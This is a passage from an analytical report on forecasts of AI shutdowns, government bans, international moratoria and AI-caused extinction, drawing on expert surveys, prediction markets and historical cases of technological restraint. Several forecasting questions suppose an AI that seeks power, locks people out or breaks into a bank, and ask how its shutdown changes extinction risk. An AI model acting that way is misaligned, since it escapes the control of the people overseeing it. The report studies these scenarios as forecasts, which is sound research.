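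ZA50 depended less on any one superforecaster. When the researchers repeatedly resampled the responses, it won 87% of its comparisons with other questions due between 2050 and 2070, the best record in that group. Its average was also steady, at 1.71% in the quick round and 1.59% in the main survey, though several people's answers moved noticeably in opposite directions. Among the experts, it won only 47% of its comparisons. Resampling eight people's responses also can't show how other people would have answered.

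Some of the starting forecasts also changed between surveys. In a follow-up survey in early 2024, seven of the superforecasters gave extinction an average probability of 0.94%, compared with 0.25% in the main survey. Five hadn't changed their forecasts, but one had gone from 0.1% to 0.4% and another from 1% to 4.2%.

All these scores rely on people predicting how they would change their minds. Dai and colleagues instead measure how beliefs actually change. For each of 293 questions on the prediction market Polymarket, they had AI models write a smaller question meant to be informative about the original, then compared Polymarket's prices before and after the smaller question's answer came out. The best models only narrowly beat a baseline that used randomly chosen times. The test used AI models rather than people, but it suggests that it is hard to pick the news that will change a forecast.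 McCaslin and colleagues propose re-surveying participants once the 2030 questions have answers, to see whether they update as they said they would.

### How a protective act can raise the forecast

It may seem odd that the shutdown of a power-seeking AI makes forecasters more pessimistic, since developers would presumably shut it down to prevent a disaster. Will Aldred raised a similar puzzle in a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's online summary of the study. Aldred accepted that a warning shot, meaning an alarming incident short of catastrophe, is evidence that AI is dangerous. But it could also push companies, governments and the public to take the danger seriously, and Aldred couldn't see why the experts were so confident that this benefit would be outweighed.

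In its reply, the institute first warned against reading too much into the answers of four to six people. It took the comment to be about the lockout question, on which the experts' relative risk was 1.9, and suggested that the experts might not expect that kind of incident to provoke a useful response. In the institute's earlier debate, worried participants had said that a series of escalating warning shots that killed many people or caused enormous damage would lower their forecast of catastrophe, mostly for Aldred's reason. Many of these participants were the same kind of people as the experts in *Conditional Trees*, and some were the same individuals, so the experts apparently don't think every warning shot is bad news on balance.

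An invented example shows how a shutdown can protect people and still be bad news. Suppose there is a 20% chance that AI is dangerous, and that otherwise it is harmless. Developers carry out a shutdown in 60% of the dangerous worlds. They also do so in 10% of the harmless ones. In a dangerous world, a shutdown cuts the chance of extinction from 40% to 10%. In a harmless world, AI never causes extinction. Out of 1,000 possible worlds, the expected numbers are:

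| | Worlds | Extinctions |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI, shutdown | 120 | 12 |
| Dangerous AI, no shutdown | 80 | 32 |
| Harmless AI, shutdown | 80 | 0 |
| Harmless AI, no shutdown | 720 | 0 |

A shutdown happens in 200 worlds, and 12 of those (6%) end in extinction. Of the other 800 worlds, 32 (4%) end in extinction. Someone who knew only the overall risk of 4.4% should therefore become more worried on hearing of a shutdown, even though shutdowns in this example never do any harm and prevent 36 extinctions. The news raises the probability that AI is dangerous from 20% to 60%, which slightly outweighs the protection the shutdown provides.

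Which effect is larger depends on the numbers. If a shutdown cut the risk in dangerous worlds to 5% instead of 10%, the probability of extinction given a shutdown would be 3%, and news of a shutdown would be reassuring.

The example also shows that an event can have a low value of information and still greatly affect the risk. A shutdown cuts any danger that exists by three quarters, but learning whether one had happened would remove only about 0.4% of the uncertainty about extinction, because the alarming and reassuring effects almost cancel out. The superforecasters' low score for compute limits could likewise reflect two opposite effects, or it could equally mean that they expected compute limits to make no difference.

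### Learning of a shutdown and ordering one

Suppose a world government in the same example ordered a shutdown in all 1,000 worlds, without knowing which were dangerous. There would be 20 extinctions, a risk of 2%. If it instead prevented every shutdown, there would be 80, a risk of 8%. By contrast, the risk is 6% for someone who learns that a shutdown happened in their world and 4% for someone who learns that none did. An order that applies everywhere is no evidence about whether AI is dangerous, so it changes the risk only through its protective effect.

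Survey respondents answered a question about what they would learn from an event. McCaslin and colleagues did not restrict interviewees to events that cause or prevent extinction, and didn't ask which of the links were causal. A relative risk of 1.4 or 2.4 is therefore no argument for or against shutting down a dangerous system, because people could give the same figure whether they think shutdowns help or are useless.

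Unlike a distant forecaster, a developer who has just watched its AI break into a bank already knows much of the bad news. If the developer is now sure that the AI is dangerous, the relevant comparison in the example is between 10% with a shutdown and 40% without one.

Better decisions about when to shut AI down can even make a shutdown look like a worse sign. The next table changes only how well developers in the example recognise danger.

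| Developers' judgement | Shutdown if AI is dangerous | Shutdown if AI is harmless | Extinction given shutdown | Extinction given no shutdown | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blind | 20% | 20% | 2% | 8% | 6.8% |
| As in the example | 60% | 10% | 6% | 4% | 4.4% |
| Sharper | 90% | 10% | 6.9% | 1.1% | 2.6% |

With blind judgement, extinction is much less likely after a shutdown than without one, but the overall risk is the highest of the three cases. With sharper judgement, extinction is more than six times as likely after a shutdown as without one, yet the overall risk is lowest because developers rarely leave a dangerous system running. Someone who read the conditional forecasts as policy advice would therefore prefer blind judgement, even though it carries the most risk.

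ZA50 is harder to interpret than the example because a yes requires both an AI that misbehaves and developers who respond. A no could mean that AI never sought power, that it sought power and nobody noticed, that its developers noticed and left it running, or that it wiped out humanity before anyone tried to stop it. The experts' 0.6 averages over all of these possibilities, although only the first is reassuring.

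To isolate the effect of the shutdown, a survey would have to describe an AI that has already sought power, then ask for the risk of extinction both if its developers try to disable it and if they don't. Even then, forecasters might assume that developers act only in the worst cases. The study didn't include such a pair of questions. One interviewee proposed an AI disaster that would lead the United States, China and other countries to coordinate closely on safety. The researchers turned this into a question about an international body that would verify compliance with standards for AI development, but the question didn't reach the shortlist.

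The shortlist did include a question about political neglect, in which spending on AI is very high, specialists think most economically useful systems would be dangerous, and the US Congress pays the subject little attention. Five experts gave this scenario a 19% chance by 2070 and an average relative risk of 4.2, three times their relative risk for a shutdown attempt. They may think dangerous AI is much worse when nobody responds, but the question also assumes the danger is widespread, so neglect may explain only part of the difference.

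## What forecasters predict about bans, moratoria and extinction

Forecasters in a large survey think some government will probably restrict the release of an AI model within a few years. A ban on a broad class of AI looks much less likely. Traders on play-money markets give a US ban and an international moratorium each about a one-in-five chance, with deadlines in the 2030s. Most groups of forecasters put the chance of AI-caused extinction by 2100 at 3% or less. The evidence tends to be weaker for more drastic events, because some of the markets on bans and moratoria have fewer than a dozen traders.

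### Restrictions on single models

The survey comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which the Forecasting Research Institute questions roughly once a month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts who disagree a good deal. Differences between experts account for about half of the variation in their forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty accounts for the rest. The institute also questions about 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public.

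In the panel's ninth wave, from 19 May to 10 June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked when the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. The median expert gave this a 25% chance by 2028, 50% by 2030 and 75% by 2034. The median superforecaster also gave 50% by 2030. The institute's summary doesn't include the number of respondents for this wave.

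These figures imply a fairly steady yearly chance of a restriction. If there has been none by 2028, the median expert's forecasts imply a one-in-three chance of one in the next two years, or about 18% a year. From 2030 to 2034 the rate is about 16% a year. The experts don't seem to think governments will wait for AGI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert in the previous wave gave AGI an 80% chance of arriving before 2100 and, if it does, expected it around 2050.

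Panellists who expected an early restriction noted that Anthropic had voluntarily withheld its Mythos model, which they took as evidence that AI was already dangerous enough for governments to act. They thought the EU might act first, using powers under Article 93 of its AI Act that were due to take effect in August 2026. Those who expected a later date replied that governments don't need to hold models back if companies do so themselves. They added that governments usually regulate how people use a technology and seldom stop its publication.

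Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 through an export-control directive. This did not settle the question, because the criteria require a government to restrict a model's initial release, which could include delaying it, and Anthropic had already released both models. Under the broader definition of a government restriction, which includes withdrawing a model, the event has already happened. The directive fits the late-date forecasters' argument fairly well, since the government restricted access after the models were released.

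Traders have also taken voluntary restraint seriously. On 10 October 2026, Polymarket bettors with real money gave a 40% chance that Anthropic would stop training models by the end of the month, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Polymarket puts a 40% chance on Anthropic pausing AI training this month* (2026). A training pause would be a much smaller event than a shutdown of the company's AI, because every existing model would keep running.

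### A national ban

In April 2025, Manifold's market on whether the US will ban AI research by the end of 2037 stood at 20%, with 97 traders. To count, a ban has to apply in every state, through either federal action or separate state bans. The market's creator thought an executive order should also count, unless it was so plainly unconstitutional that nobody would enforce it.

A 20% probability spread evenly over the time remaining is a little under 2% a year. The price predates the Sanders–Casar bill, the June directive and the alarm after Coxon's resignation, so it is weak evidence of what traders would think now.

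In April 2026, Orrery, a site that tracks the real-money prediction market Polymarket, showed about a 27–28% chance of new federal AI legislation by the end of the year. The law would have to contain at least one provision from a list, such as a ban on creating or releasing specific AI systems, or a limit on training. One narrow clause in a large bill might be enough, which probably explains why Polymarket's traders gave this higher odds within nine months than Manifold's traders gave a general ban over twelve years.

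Manifold's question *Will any country officially ban or heavily restrict the use of advanced AI systems before 2027?* has even looser criteria. It stood at 32% in May 2026, with ten traders. A licensing scheme that keeps most companies from selling AI also counts, as does an operational ban in key sectors, so this is mainly a forecast about strict regulation in at least one country.

### An international moratorium

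Manifold's *Will there be an international moratorium on frontier AGI development* put the chance of one by the end of 2033 at 23% as of March 2026, when only nine people had traded. Its unusually detailed rules require governments to halt the training of the most advanced systems beyond a defined threshold, or to impose strict limits on compute or capability that are clearly meant to prevent AGI. Governments must also back this with real enforcement, such as inspections, chip controls or penalties.

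Either the United States, China, the EU and the United Kingdom must all adopt the moratorium, or some of the major powers must adopt it and commit to stopping everyone else with sanctions or export controls and with credible threats of escalation, which may include cyber or military action. The question could therefore resolve yes under an American-led coalition even if China continued developing advanced AI. The rules set no minimum duration and don't require evidence that AI progress has slowed.

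The prices for the ban and the moratorium seem inconsistent. If the United States joined a binding moratorium, it would probably make some general AI research illegal at home, so the ban question would resolve yes too. The ban question also runs four years longer. A US ban should therefore be at least about as likely as the moratorium, but its price is three points lower. The difference could make sense if the moratorium worked entirely through chip controls or didn't include the United States. A simpler explanation is that the two prices are eleven months apart and a single trader could have moved either by three points.

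In March 2026, Manifold's *AI Singularity (props)*, with ten traders, gave a 6% chance that the United States and China would sign an agreement before 2027 restricting frontier AI research in order to reduce extinction risk. That is nearly 8% a year, compared with about 3% a year for the full moratorium. It seems reasonable that the agreement is more likely, because it needs fewer signatories and no particular means of enforcement. Plan A gives a similar estimate of 5–20% for something like a verified US–China slowdown, but sets no deadline.

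In 2023, Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute held a two-day workshop that considered a moratorium. The institute had just published an open letter calling for a six-month pause. About 20 specialists and professional forecasters worked from four scenarios for 2030 and forecast how particular policies would change the odds of various developments. Five or six people answered each question on average, and the organisers described the forecasts as having "low to moderate resilience".

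One scenario ended in a pause. In the participants' story, terrorists use a language model to blackmail politicians in several countries, partly with fabricated video. Some of the victims resign, several kill themselves and another is assassinated. The scandal leads to a treaty that bans training runs above about 10²⁸ operations. China resists at first, then joins because access to AI chips depends on joining. The treaty's threshold is a thousand times the one in the House version of the Sanders–Casar bill.

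The story explains how a moratorium could happen but doesn't assign it a probability. It assumes that China is at least five years behind and has never trained a model as good as GPT-4. Chinese companies passed that level long ago, so a treaty today would need China's consent much more than the workshop's treaty did.

### Military action

The chance of an attack on AI is harder to estimate. Kendiukhov gives no prices for the markets on a military operation by 2030 or 2035, and warns that many of the listed markets have little money in them.

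Among the markets with a published price, Manifold's *AI Warning Signs* comes closest to forecasting a strike to slow a rival's AI. Its traders bet on whether one state will commit or threaten an act of aggression against another before 2030, explicitly because of the other's progress in AI. The price was 59% in September 2025, with ten traders. An openly declared strike to slow a rival's AI would count, so anyone who accepts the 59% should put its chance at no more than that, and probably far lower. Governments make many more threats than attacks, and a state might attack to capture chip factories rather than to slow AI.

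Traders consider private attacks more likely. In April 2026, the price in Manifold's *Will any data center be attacked to oppose AI development by 2030?* was 89%, from 21 traders. The market refers to Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike, but the attack need not involve a government or an airstrike. Minor vandalism doesn't count, but a break-in does if the intruders clearly meant to attack the data centre, even if guards stop them before they damage anything. The price therefore mostly reflects the chance that a few angry people will attempt an attack.

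### Total dismantling

No survey or forecasting site appears to have published a probability that people will end the operation of all advanced AI worldwide. The closest forecast is the Manifold market *Will humans deliberately cause an AI winter?*, which stood at 24% in September 2025 with 54 traders. It resolves yes if people act with the intention of pausing AI and AI capabilities apparently stop improving worldwide for at least twelve months, starting before the end of 2030. Laws, agreements between companies and sabotage all count.

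Every AI model could keep running throughout such a winter, so total dismantling must be less likely than the 24% over the same period, but the market doesn't show how much less. Motives make this market hard to resolve too. One trader asked whether a Chinese invasion of Taiwan would count if it wrecked the island's chip industry and was intended partly to slow American AI. The market's creator replied that it might, depending on how deliberate the effect on AI was, and advised traders not to be confident about the ruling.

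Manifold's similar market, *Contingent on AI being perceived as a threat*, also stood at 24% in September 2025, with 51 traders. It resolves yes only if polls in three rich countries, including the United States, show that majorities see AI as a threat to the human race, and people then cause an AI winter before 2030. The price is therefore a forecast of both events, not a conditional forecast as the name suggests. Requiring both should make the price lower than that of an AI winter alone. The two prices could be equal if traders thought the poll results were practically certain, or if they had read only the title and not the rules.

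### Catastrophe and extinction

The Forecasting Research Institute's panel counts an event as an AI catastrophe only if it kills more than a tenth of the world's population within five years, or about 800 million of roughly eight billion people. A catastrophe of that size would leave over seven billion survivors, so forecasts of catastrophe and extinction belong in separate rows.

| Event | Deadline | Forecast | Forecasters | When |
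|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government restricts an initial release | 2030 | 50% | Median expert and superforecaster, Forecasting Research Institute panel | May–June 2026 |
| US ban on AI research | End of 2037 | 20% | 97 Manifold traders | April 2025 |
| US–China agreement on frontier AI | End of 2026 | 6% | 10 Manifold traders | March 2026 |
| International moratorium | End of 2033 | 23% | 9 Manifold traders | March 2026 |
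| Deliberate AI winter | End of 2030 | 24% | 54 Manifold traders | September 2025 |
| AI catastrophe, if progress to 2030 is slow | 2100 | 2% | Median expert, same panel | May–June 2026 |
| AI catastrophe, if progress to 2030 is rapid | 2100 | 10% | Median expert, same panel | May–June 2026 |
| AI catastrophe | 2100 | 2.13% | 88 superforecasters, 2022 tournament | October 2022 |
| AI catastrophe | 2100 | 12% | 30 AI experts, 2022 tournament | October 2022 |
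| AI-caused extinction | 2100 | 0.38% | 88 superforecasters, 2022 tournament | October 2022 |
| AI-caused extinction | 2100 | 3% | 29 AI experts, 2022 tournament | October 2022 |
| AI-caused extinction | 2100 | 0.25% (average) | 8 superforecasters, *Conditional Trees* | July 2023 |
| AI-caused extinction | 2100 | 17% (average) | 11 experts, *Conditional Trees* | July 2023 |
| AI-caused extinction | 2100 | 1%, later 2% | 44, later 76, Metaculus forecasters | 2025 |
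| AI-caused extinction | 2100 | 14% | 814 traders in Dillard's market | June 2026 |

The 2022 figures come from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October that year. Rose Hadshar explains in an analysis written with the institute that 169 forecasters worked in teams, tried to persuade one another and wrote up their reasons. Forecasts for 2100 can't be scored soon enough to reward participants for accuracy, so the organisers rewarded them partly for predicting what the other forecasters would say.

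The 2026 panel forecast the risk of catastrophe under a slow and a rapid scenario for AI progress. In the slow scenario, AI is only a capable assistant to human workers in 2030. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical work. The median expert puts the risk by 2030 at 0.08% with slow progress and 1% with rapid progress, about twelve times as high. By 2050 the figures are 1% and 5%. In the rapid scenario, the experts attribute about two thirds of catastrophic risk this century to AI.

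The slow scenario may already deserve less weight. In April and May 2026, the panel's median expert expected that by the end of the year the best AI would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a skilled person 3.4 hours. The evaluation group METR reported on 8 May that a preview of Mythos had reached 3.1 hours.

Even so, the 2026 experts are no more pessimistic than the AI experts in the 2022 tournament. They put the chance of a catastrophe by 2100 at 10%, assuming rapid progress, while the 2022 experts put it at 12% without assuming anything about the speed of progress. The panels contain different people, so this doesn't show that experts have become less worried, but there is little sign in these forecasts that four years of fast progress made them more worried.

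Dividing the tournament's median extinction forecasts by its median catastrophe forecasts implies that a catastrophe would lead to extinction about 18% of the time for the superforecasters and 25% for the experts. If the same proportions held for the 2026 panel, its 10% catastrophe risk in the rapid scenario would correspond to an extinction risk of about 2%. This conversion is crude because a ratio of medians need not match anybody's actual beliefs. On a separate question, Metaculus forecasters (329 by June 2026) give a 30% chance that an AI catastrophe, if one occurs, will reduce the population by at least 95%. A 95% reduction would still leave about 400 million people, so the chance of extinction given a catastrophe has to be lower than 30%.

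Some surveys count much smaller events as "catastrophic." MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports a survey in which experts gave each of 18 out of 24 kinds of AI risk at least a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes within five years. According to *New paper prioritizing risks from AI*, a summary of the same survey of 272 experts, a catastrophic outcome could mean more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. A million deaths is roughly one eight-hundredth of the Forecasting Research Institute's threshold, so the two surveys could both be right even though their headline results seem to conflict sharply.

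The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gives a 62% chance that AI will cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage in a single event by 2050. The median superforecaster gives 70%, and the median member of the public gives 35%. Some panellists expect such events to prompt protective laws before anything kills a tenth of humanity, so they already factor some government restraint into their low catastrophe forecasts.

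### What societies have given up before

History offers a rough check on the market prices. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* collects cases in which someone could have gained a lot from a technology but held back because of harms that would fall mainly on others. AI Impacts, a research group that Katja Grace co-founded, hopes the cases will help predict how attitudes to dangerous AI might affect its development. Because the project looks specifically for examples of restraint, its list can show that restraint is possible, but estimating a base rate would also require counting the technologies that nobody resisted.

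More than thirty countries have generated nuclear power, and at least two of them, Italy and Germany, closed all their plants mainly because the public turned against them. That is about 6% over some seventy years. Ten countries have built nuclear weapons, and one of them, South Africa, dismantled its arsenal, which makes 10%. Both rates are well below a 20% chance of a ban in one particular country within thirteen years.

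A ban could meet the markets' criteria without going as far as these countries did, though. A limit on the size of neural networks would count as a US ban, even though America would keep nearly all the AI it has. Partial limits like this are much more common. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere and moved their tests underground. France and China did not join and kept testing in the atmosphere for years. A training run in an ordinary data centre is much easier to hide than those explosions, which other countries could detect from far away.

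*What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project* (Korzekwa, 2023) describes how the United States restrained nuclear power without banning it. Safety rules raised the cost of building a plant about tenfold. Until around 1970, plants had been getting cheaper as companies built more of them, but opposition and regulation reduced construction, so engineers had fewer chances to learn how to build them cheaply. Korzekwa thinks restricting the use of AI might slow its development in the same way, but is very unsure, because a company could keep improving dangerous systems while deploying hardly any of them.

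AI can also pay off far sooner than a nuclear plant. A commenter on *Muddling along is more likely than dystopia*, a post on the website LessWrong, points out that a company can train and deploy an AI system within a year and perhaps break even a few years later. Politicians who obstruct AI therefore give up benefits that voters and investors can already see. One country's norms also don't bind its neighbors. Italians could reject nuclear power while the French built more of it, but similar restraint on AI would not protect even the country that chose it if a single system built elsewhere could endanger everyone.

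The obvious precedent for an international ban is the 1972 convention prohibiting biological weapons, which most states have joined. The Soviet Union signed it and went on to run an enormous secret programme, which Korzekwa gives as the best example of a government doing in secret what the world considers unethical. Biological weapons were fairly easy to renounce because they are hard to control in battle and have no civilian market, whereas AI has both military and commercial uses, often in the same model. Scher (2025), in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, uses arms-control agreements as a model for an AI treaty, but concedes that inspectors would struggle to tell benign AI from dangerous AI.

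Bans on human cloning look more successful. Many countries prohibit it, and nobody has verifiably produced a cloned baby. But few people ever wanted one, and would-be parents have other options. By contrast, hundreds of millions of people already use AI, and businesses are rebuilding their work around it.

Korzekwa's other two cases involve much larger benefits. Cooling the planet by spraying particles into the upper atmosphere might be worth $1–10 trillion a year and cost a thousandth as much, yet climate scientists and activists have prevented even small experiments. Human challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine, might have brought covid vaccines forward by more than a month, but ethics boards and medical norms prevented the trials until several vaccines had approval. Regulators are cautious because they take the blame when something they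 approve goes wrong and get little credit when it goes well, but AI developers don't need approval from a comparable board for a training run.

The restraint on climate engineering also proved fragile. After the prominent climate scientist Paul Crutzen published a paper on the subject in 2006, the number of papers about it rose more than twentyfold within two years. This kind of taboo works best on a young field, and AI research already has a huge literature and many people who have staked their careers on it. Korzekwa's biggest doubt about all three cases is whether anyone was really tempted, because the benefits would have been spread across the public and no single company could have captured them. AI companies clearly believe they can profit from the technology they are building.

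The fairest comparison for totally dismantling AI is probably with technologies that people use for almost everything, such as steam power, electricity and computers. No society seems to have permanently given one up on purpose. A standard way to get a probability from such a record is Laplace's rule of succession, which says that an event that has happened *s* times in *n* cases has a probability of (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2) in the next case. With twenty such technologies and no abandonments, the chance that people will ever abandon the next one is 1/22, or about 5%. Five technologies would give 14% and fifty about 2%, so the estimate depends heavily on which technologies are listed. The rule also treats AI as one more technology of the same kind, which is the first assumption that people who expect AI to cause human extinction would reject.

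## Why prices and surveys on the two questions are hard to compare

Traders can collect on a correct bet that people will shut AI down, but not on a correct bet that AI will wipe out humanity. The table shows what each kind of share earns if a trader holds it to the end, assuming for simplicity that both markets use real money and that a winning share pays one dollar. The prices are 14% for AI-caused extinction by 2100 in Dillard's market and 23% for an international moratorium by the end of 2033 in Manifold's.

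| Share | If the event happens | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction "yes", 14 cents | Wins a dollar, but nobody is left to collect it | Loses 14 cents |
| Extinction "no", 86 cents | Loses 86 cents that nobody could have spent | Gains 14 cents |
| Moratorium "yes", 23 cents | Gains 77 cents | Loses 23 cents |
| Moratorium "no", 77 cents | Loses 77 cents | Gains 23 cents |

A trader with 86 cents can keep the cash or buy a "no" share in a market on human extinction, which pays a dollar if humanity survives. Both are worthless if humanity dies out, but the share is worth 14 cents more than the cash if it survives. The share is therefore never the worse choice, even for someone who thinks extinction is 99% likely. This holds even when "yes" trades at one cent, because "no" then costs 99 cents and still gains a cent if humanity survives. Selling "yes" amounts to buying "no", so a trader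 who cared only about money and didn't mind waiting would sell "yes" at any positive price.

Lehmann (2024), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, describes the same problem for a company that wants to know its chance of going bankrupt next quarter. If the company pays its adviser only after the quarter ends, the adviser earns the most by answering zero, whatever the real risk.

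A trader who puts the chance of a moratorium at 40% has reason to buy moratorium shares at 23 cents, and one who puts it at 10% has reason to sell. But the risk of extinction can distort the price. In the earlier example with constant yearly rates, shutdown had a 35.2% chance and extinction 17.6%. A trader who counts only the 82.4% of futures in which someone is left to collect would pay up to 43 cents (35.2 / 82.4) for a share in an event with a 35% chance.

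### Why extinction prices stay above zero

Most traders mind waiting. In mid-2026, a "no" share in Dillard's market had about 73 years to run, and growing from 86 cents to a dollar over that time is a return of about 0.2% a year. A savings account at 3% would turn the same 86 cents into roughly $7.50. At that interest rate, a dollar in 2100 is worth about 11 cents today, so buying "no" to hold to the end makes sense only once the "yes" price passes 89 cents. Below that, holding "no" to the end earns less than the savings account, and holding "yes" to the end is never profitable, so the price can be almost anything under 89 cents. If the market had four years to run instead of 73, buying "no" would make sense once "yes" passed about 11 cents.

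The long wait for a payout affects the moratorium price too. In March 2026, a "no" share cost 77 cents, which offered a return of about 3.4% a year. A trader who was certain there would be no moratorium, but could earn 3% a year elsewhere, would stop buying "no" at about 79 cents, leaving the implied chance of a moratorium at 21%. The actual price of 23% is barely higher, so it is poor evidence that traders think a moratorium has a real chance. Mana, Manifold's play currency, can't earn bank interest, but traders can still seek a faster return in markets that end sooner.

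Manifold has tried lending traders back part of their stakes. In the comments on its market *If humanity avoids AI Doom until 2060*, one user calculated that after two months of daily loans only about 9% of the original stake would still be tied up. Another replied that a cap on borrowing now prevented this.

Traders can also profit from a bet on extinction by selling it before the market resolves. Someone who buys at 14 cents and sells at 20 after a frightening news story makes 6 cents, so the price is partly a forecast of how worried other people will become. In a few strange futures, "yes" would pay out with traders still around to collect. A trader called jack pointed out that Manifold's market on human extinction before 2030 counts only biological humans, so this could happen if everybody had uploaded their minds to computers.

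### Polls weighted by play money

One commenter on Kendiukhov's list of AI doom markets described many of them as "mana-weighted polls", which seems right. A good poll uses a representative sample and counts each person once, whereas respondents on Manifold select themselves and have more influence if they bet more mana.

The number of respondents is often very small. In April 2026, Manifold's market *If AI wipes out humanity, which organization(s) will be primarily responsible* had eight traders, and OpenAI was at 24%. By May it had nine traders, and OpenAI was at 48%. About 50 mana of additional trading had doubled the price, a small amount given that new users get 1,000 mana for signing up.

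More traders don't necessarily mean more serious answers, since a joke bet costs its author very little when it won't resolve for generations. By July 2025, 349 people had traded in Manifold's *If Artificial General Intelligence has an okay outcome*, a market on what the reason for a good outcome would be. The leading answer, at 15%, was "We create a truth economy", with a link to a market run by a user called Krantz. Next came "Eliezer finally listens to Krantz" at 14%, and then a long insult to Yudkowsky's reasoning at 12%. Self-promotion and jokes therefore made up about two fifths of the total.

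Another Manifold market has the same title but a tidier list of options. In February 2026, with 593 traders, the leading answers were that some fairly ordinary training method "just works" (19%) and that progress is gradual enough for safety research to keep up (18%). The option for something wonderful that isn't on the list had another 16%, but the meaning of that option changes whenever someone adds a new one.

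Defenders of extinction markets reply that the prices look much like expert survey results, so the odd payoffs can't be doing much harm. Whether the prices match depends on the survey. Dillard's 14% is close to the 17% average among the experts in *Conditional Trees*, but it is nearly five times the 3% median among experts in the 2022 tournament and about 37 times the superforecasters' 0.38%. With surveys this far apart, almost any price up to 17% would resemble one of them.

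The method of combining answers also matters. Metaculus users gave 2% in October 2025, a seventh of Dillard's price of 14%, even though neither they nor the market's traders can collect on a correct forecast of extinction. Metaculus publishes a median, which a worried minority can hardly move, whereas a few worried traders with plenty of mana can raise a price a lot. In the earlier Metaculus snapshot, the median was 1% and the mean 19.1%, so the same forecasts gave figures on both sides of 14%. Even an exact match between the price and a survey wouldn't show that the market works, because a poll of similar people would match too.

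### Betting only on the worlds where someone survives

Traders can't collect on a correct bet that humanity will go extinct. Manifold's market on why humanity is still alive in 2035 avoids this problem by cancelling every trade if humanity is extinct. Each option can then pay out only if traders are alive to collect, so they have a reason to bet on the one they believe in. However, this also means the market doesn't estimate the chance of extinction.

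The market price for a moratorium rose from 15% in July 2025 to 17% in September on only about 120 mana of trading, and both prices predate the alarms of 2026. Both are also conditional on survival, so for a forecaster who gives humanity a 90% chance of reaching 2035, they correspond to overall probabilities of 13.5% and 15.3%.

The 15.3% is the chance that humanity survives and that the market's creator gives a moratorium the credit. It isn't the chance of a moratorium, which could also fail to prevent extinction, or could exist in a world that survived mainly for some other reason. The creator must pick the "most salient proximal cause", and the rules for doing so produce some odd results:

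| The world at the end of 2035 | Winning option |
|---|---|
| A treaty has sharply cut AI development worldwide and seems to be working | Moratorium |
| A treaty exists, but large secret projects have ignored it | Unclear: "other" or AI winter |
| Governments have a stable understanding that falls short of a moratorium | Other |
| AI is advancing fast, with no superintelligence and no serious political restraint | AI winter |
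| People have built a superintelligence and keep it confined | "Other" under the original rules, benign superintelligence under a later comment |
| A malign superintelligence has killed billions of people but not everyone | Benign superintelligence |

Someone who expects 2035 to be a faster version of 2026 should therefore bet on "AI winter". Deliberate restraint is split between two options, a moratorium and "other". In September the moratorium stood at 17% and "other" at 23%, and an unknown part of that 23% was for political arrangements weaker than a moratorium. So the price of restraint of any kind, given survival, was between 17% and 40%.

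In Manifold's 2060 version, the 56 traders could submit their own answers, which can overlap. One is that humanity coordinates worldwide to slow superintelligence down, and another is that smaller disasters turn governments and the public against AI for long enough to solve alignment. If both happened, both could score well, because experts in 2060 are supposed to grade every answer from 0 to 100%. In the 2035 market, the options' prices share a total of 100%, so a price of 17% would mean something different in each market. One answer on the 2060 list is only the name "Eliezer Yudkowsky", and none is a permanent halt or a dismantling of AI.

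The 2060 market's creator also tried to avoid tying up traders' mana for decades. The market closed after a short period of trading and returned everyone's mana. If humanity survives to 2060, a moderator will restore the stakes and settle the bets. One participant complained that this let people bet on nonsense without consequences. Another doubted that anyone could identify the main reason for survival unless humanity only narrowly escaped. The creator called the market a "weird experiment" and wasn't sure it had generated much insight.

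### What counts as a halt

A market on a shutdown can pay its winners, but only after someone judges whether a shutdown happened. Manifold's moratorium rules are more careful than most, but they are still ambiguous. Their introduction describes a halt to "training or deploying" systems beyond a threshold, while the detailed conditions refer only to training, so a treaty that let companies train any system but release none might or might not count. The rules also set no upper limit on the threshold. A ban that covered only training runs far larger than anyone plans might qualify, even though it would stop nothing for years.

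If it is unclear whether a system is advanced enough to matter, the judge is supposed to rely on how governments or leading AI laboratories describe it. These sources are not neutral, since a government that wants credit for a moratorium has an incentive to describe its rules as one. If it is unclear whether governments intend to enforce the agreement, the answer defaults to "no". This default is sensible for settling bets, but it means the price reflects expectations about what governments will announce as well as what they will do.

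Suppose the United States, China, the EU and the United Kingdom sign a binding ban on large training runs in 2031, with inspections, and in 2034 inspectors discover that several secret projects never stopped. The moratorium question would probably already have resolved "yes". The question on a US research ban might well also resolve "yes", because it counts ineffective bans. In the 2035 market, the moratorium would probably lose, because it has to appear to be working. Traders who all expected exactly this history could therefore be right to price the three questions very differently.

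Some questions depend even more on opinion. On Metaculus, 34 forecasters put an 80% chance on the policy response being "insufficient" if AI kills more than a million people before 2050. Two people could expect the same laws but disagree about whether they would be sufficient.

Extinction is easier to define, but forecasts still depend on how the question is worded. On Metaculus, the forecast for a question by the user jzima (2017) is a 1% chance of human extinction by 2100 from any cause, while forecasters gave a 2% chance to AI reducing the population below 5,000. The two forecasts are compatible only if such a collapse has at least a 50% chance of leaving survivors in 2100.

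Other discrepancies are harder to justify. In the comments on Manifold's market on extinction before 2030, jack noted that its price was below that of a market on extinction from AI alone, even though AI is only one possible cause. Jack also multiplied five Metaculus forecasts, from the arrival of early AGI to the death of the last survivors, and got a 3.6% chance of AI-caused extinction within the decade. At the time, Metaculus' forecast for extinction from all causes by 2100 was 1.4%. Multiplying the forecasts assumes that the five steps are independent, which jack thought made the result too low.

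### Scoring forecasts that nobody can check

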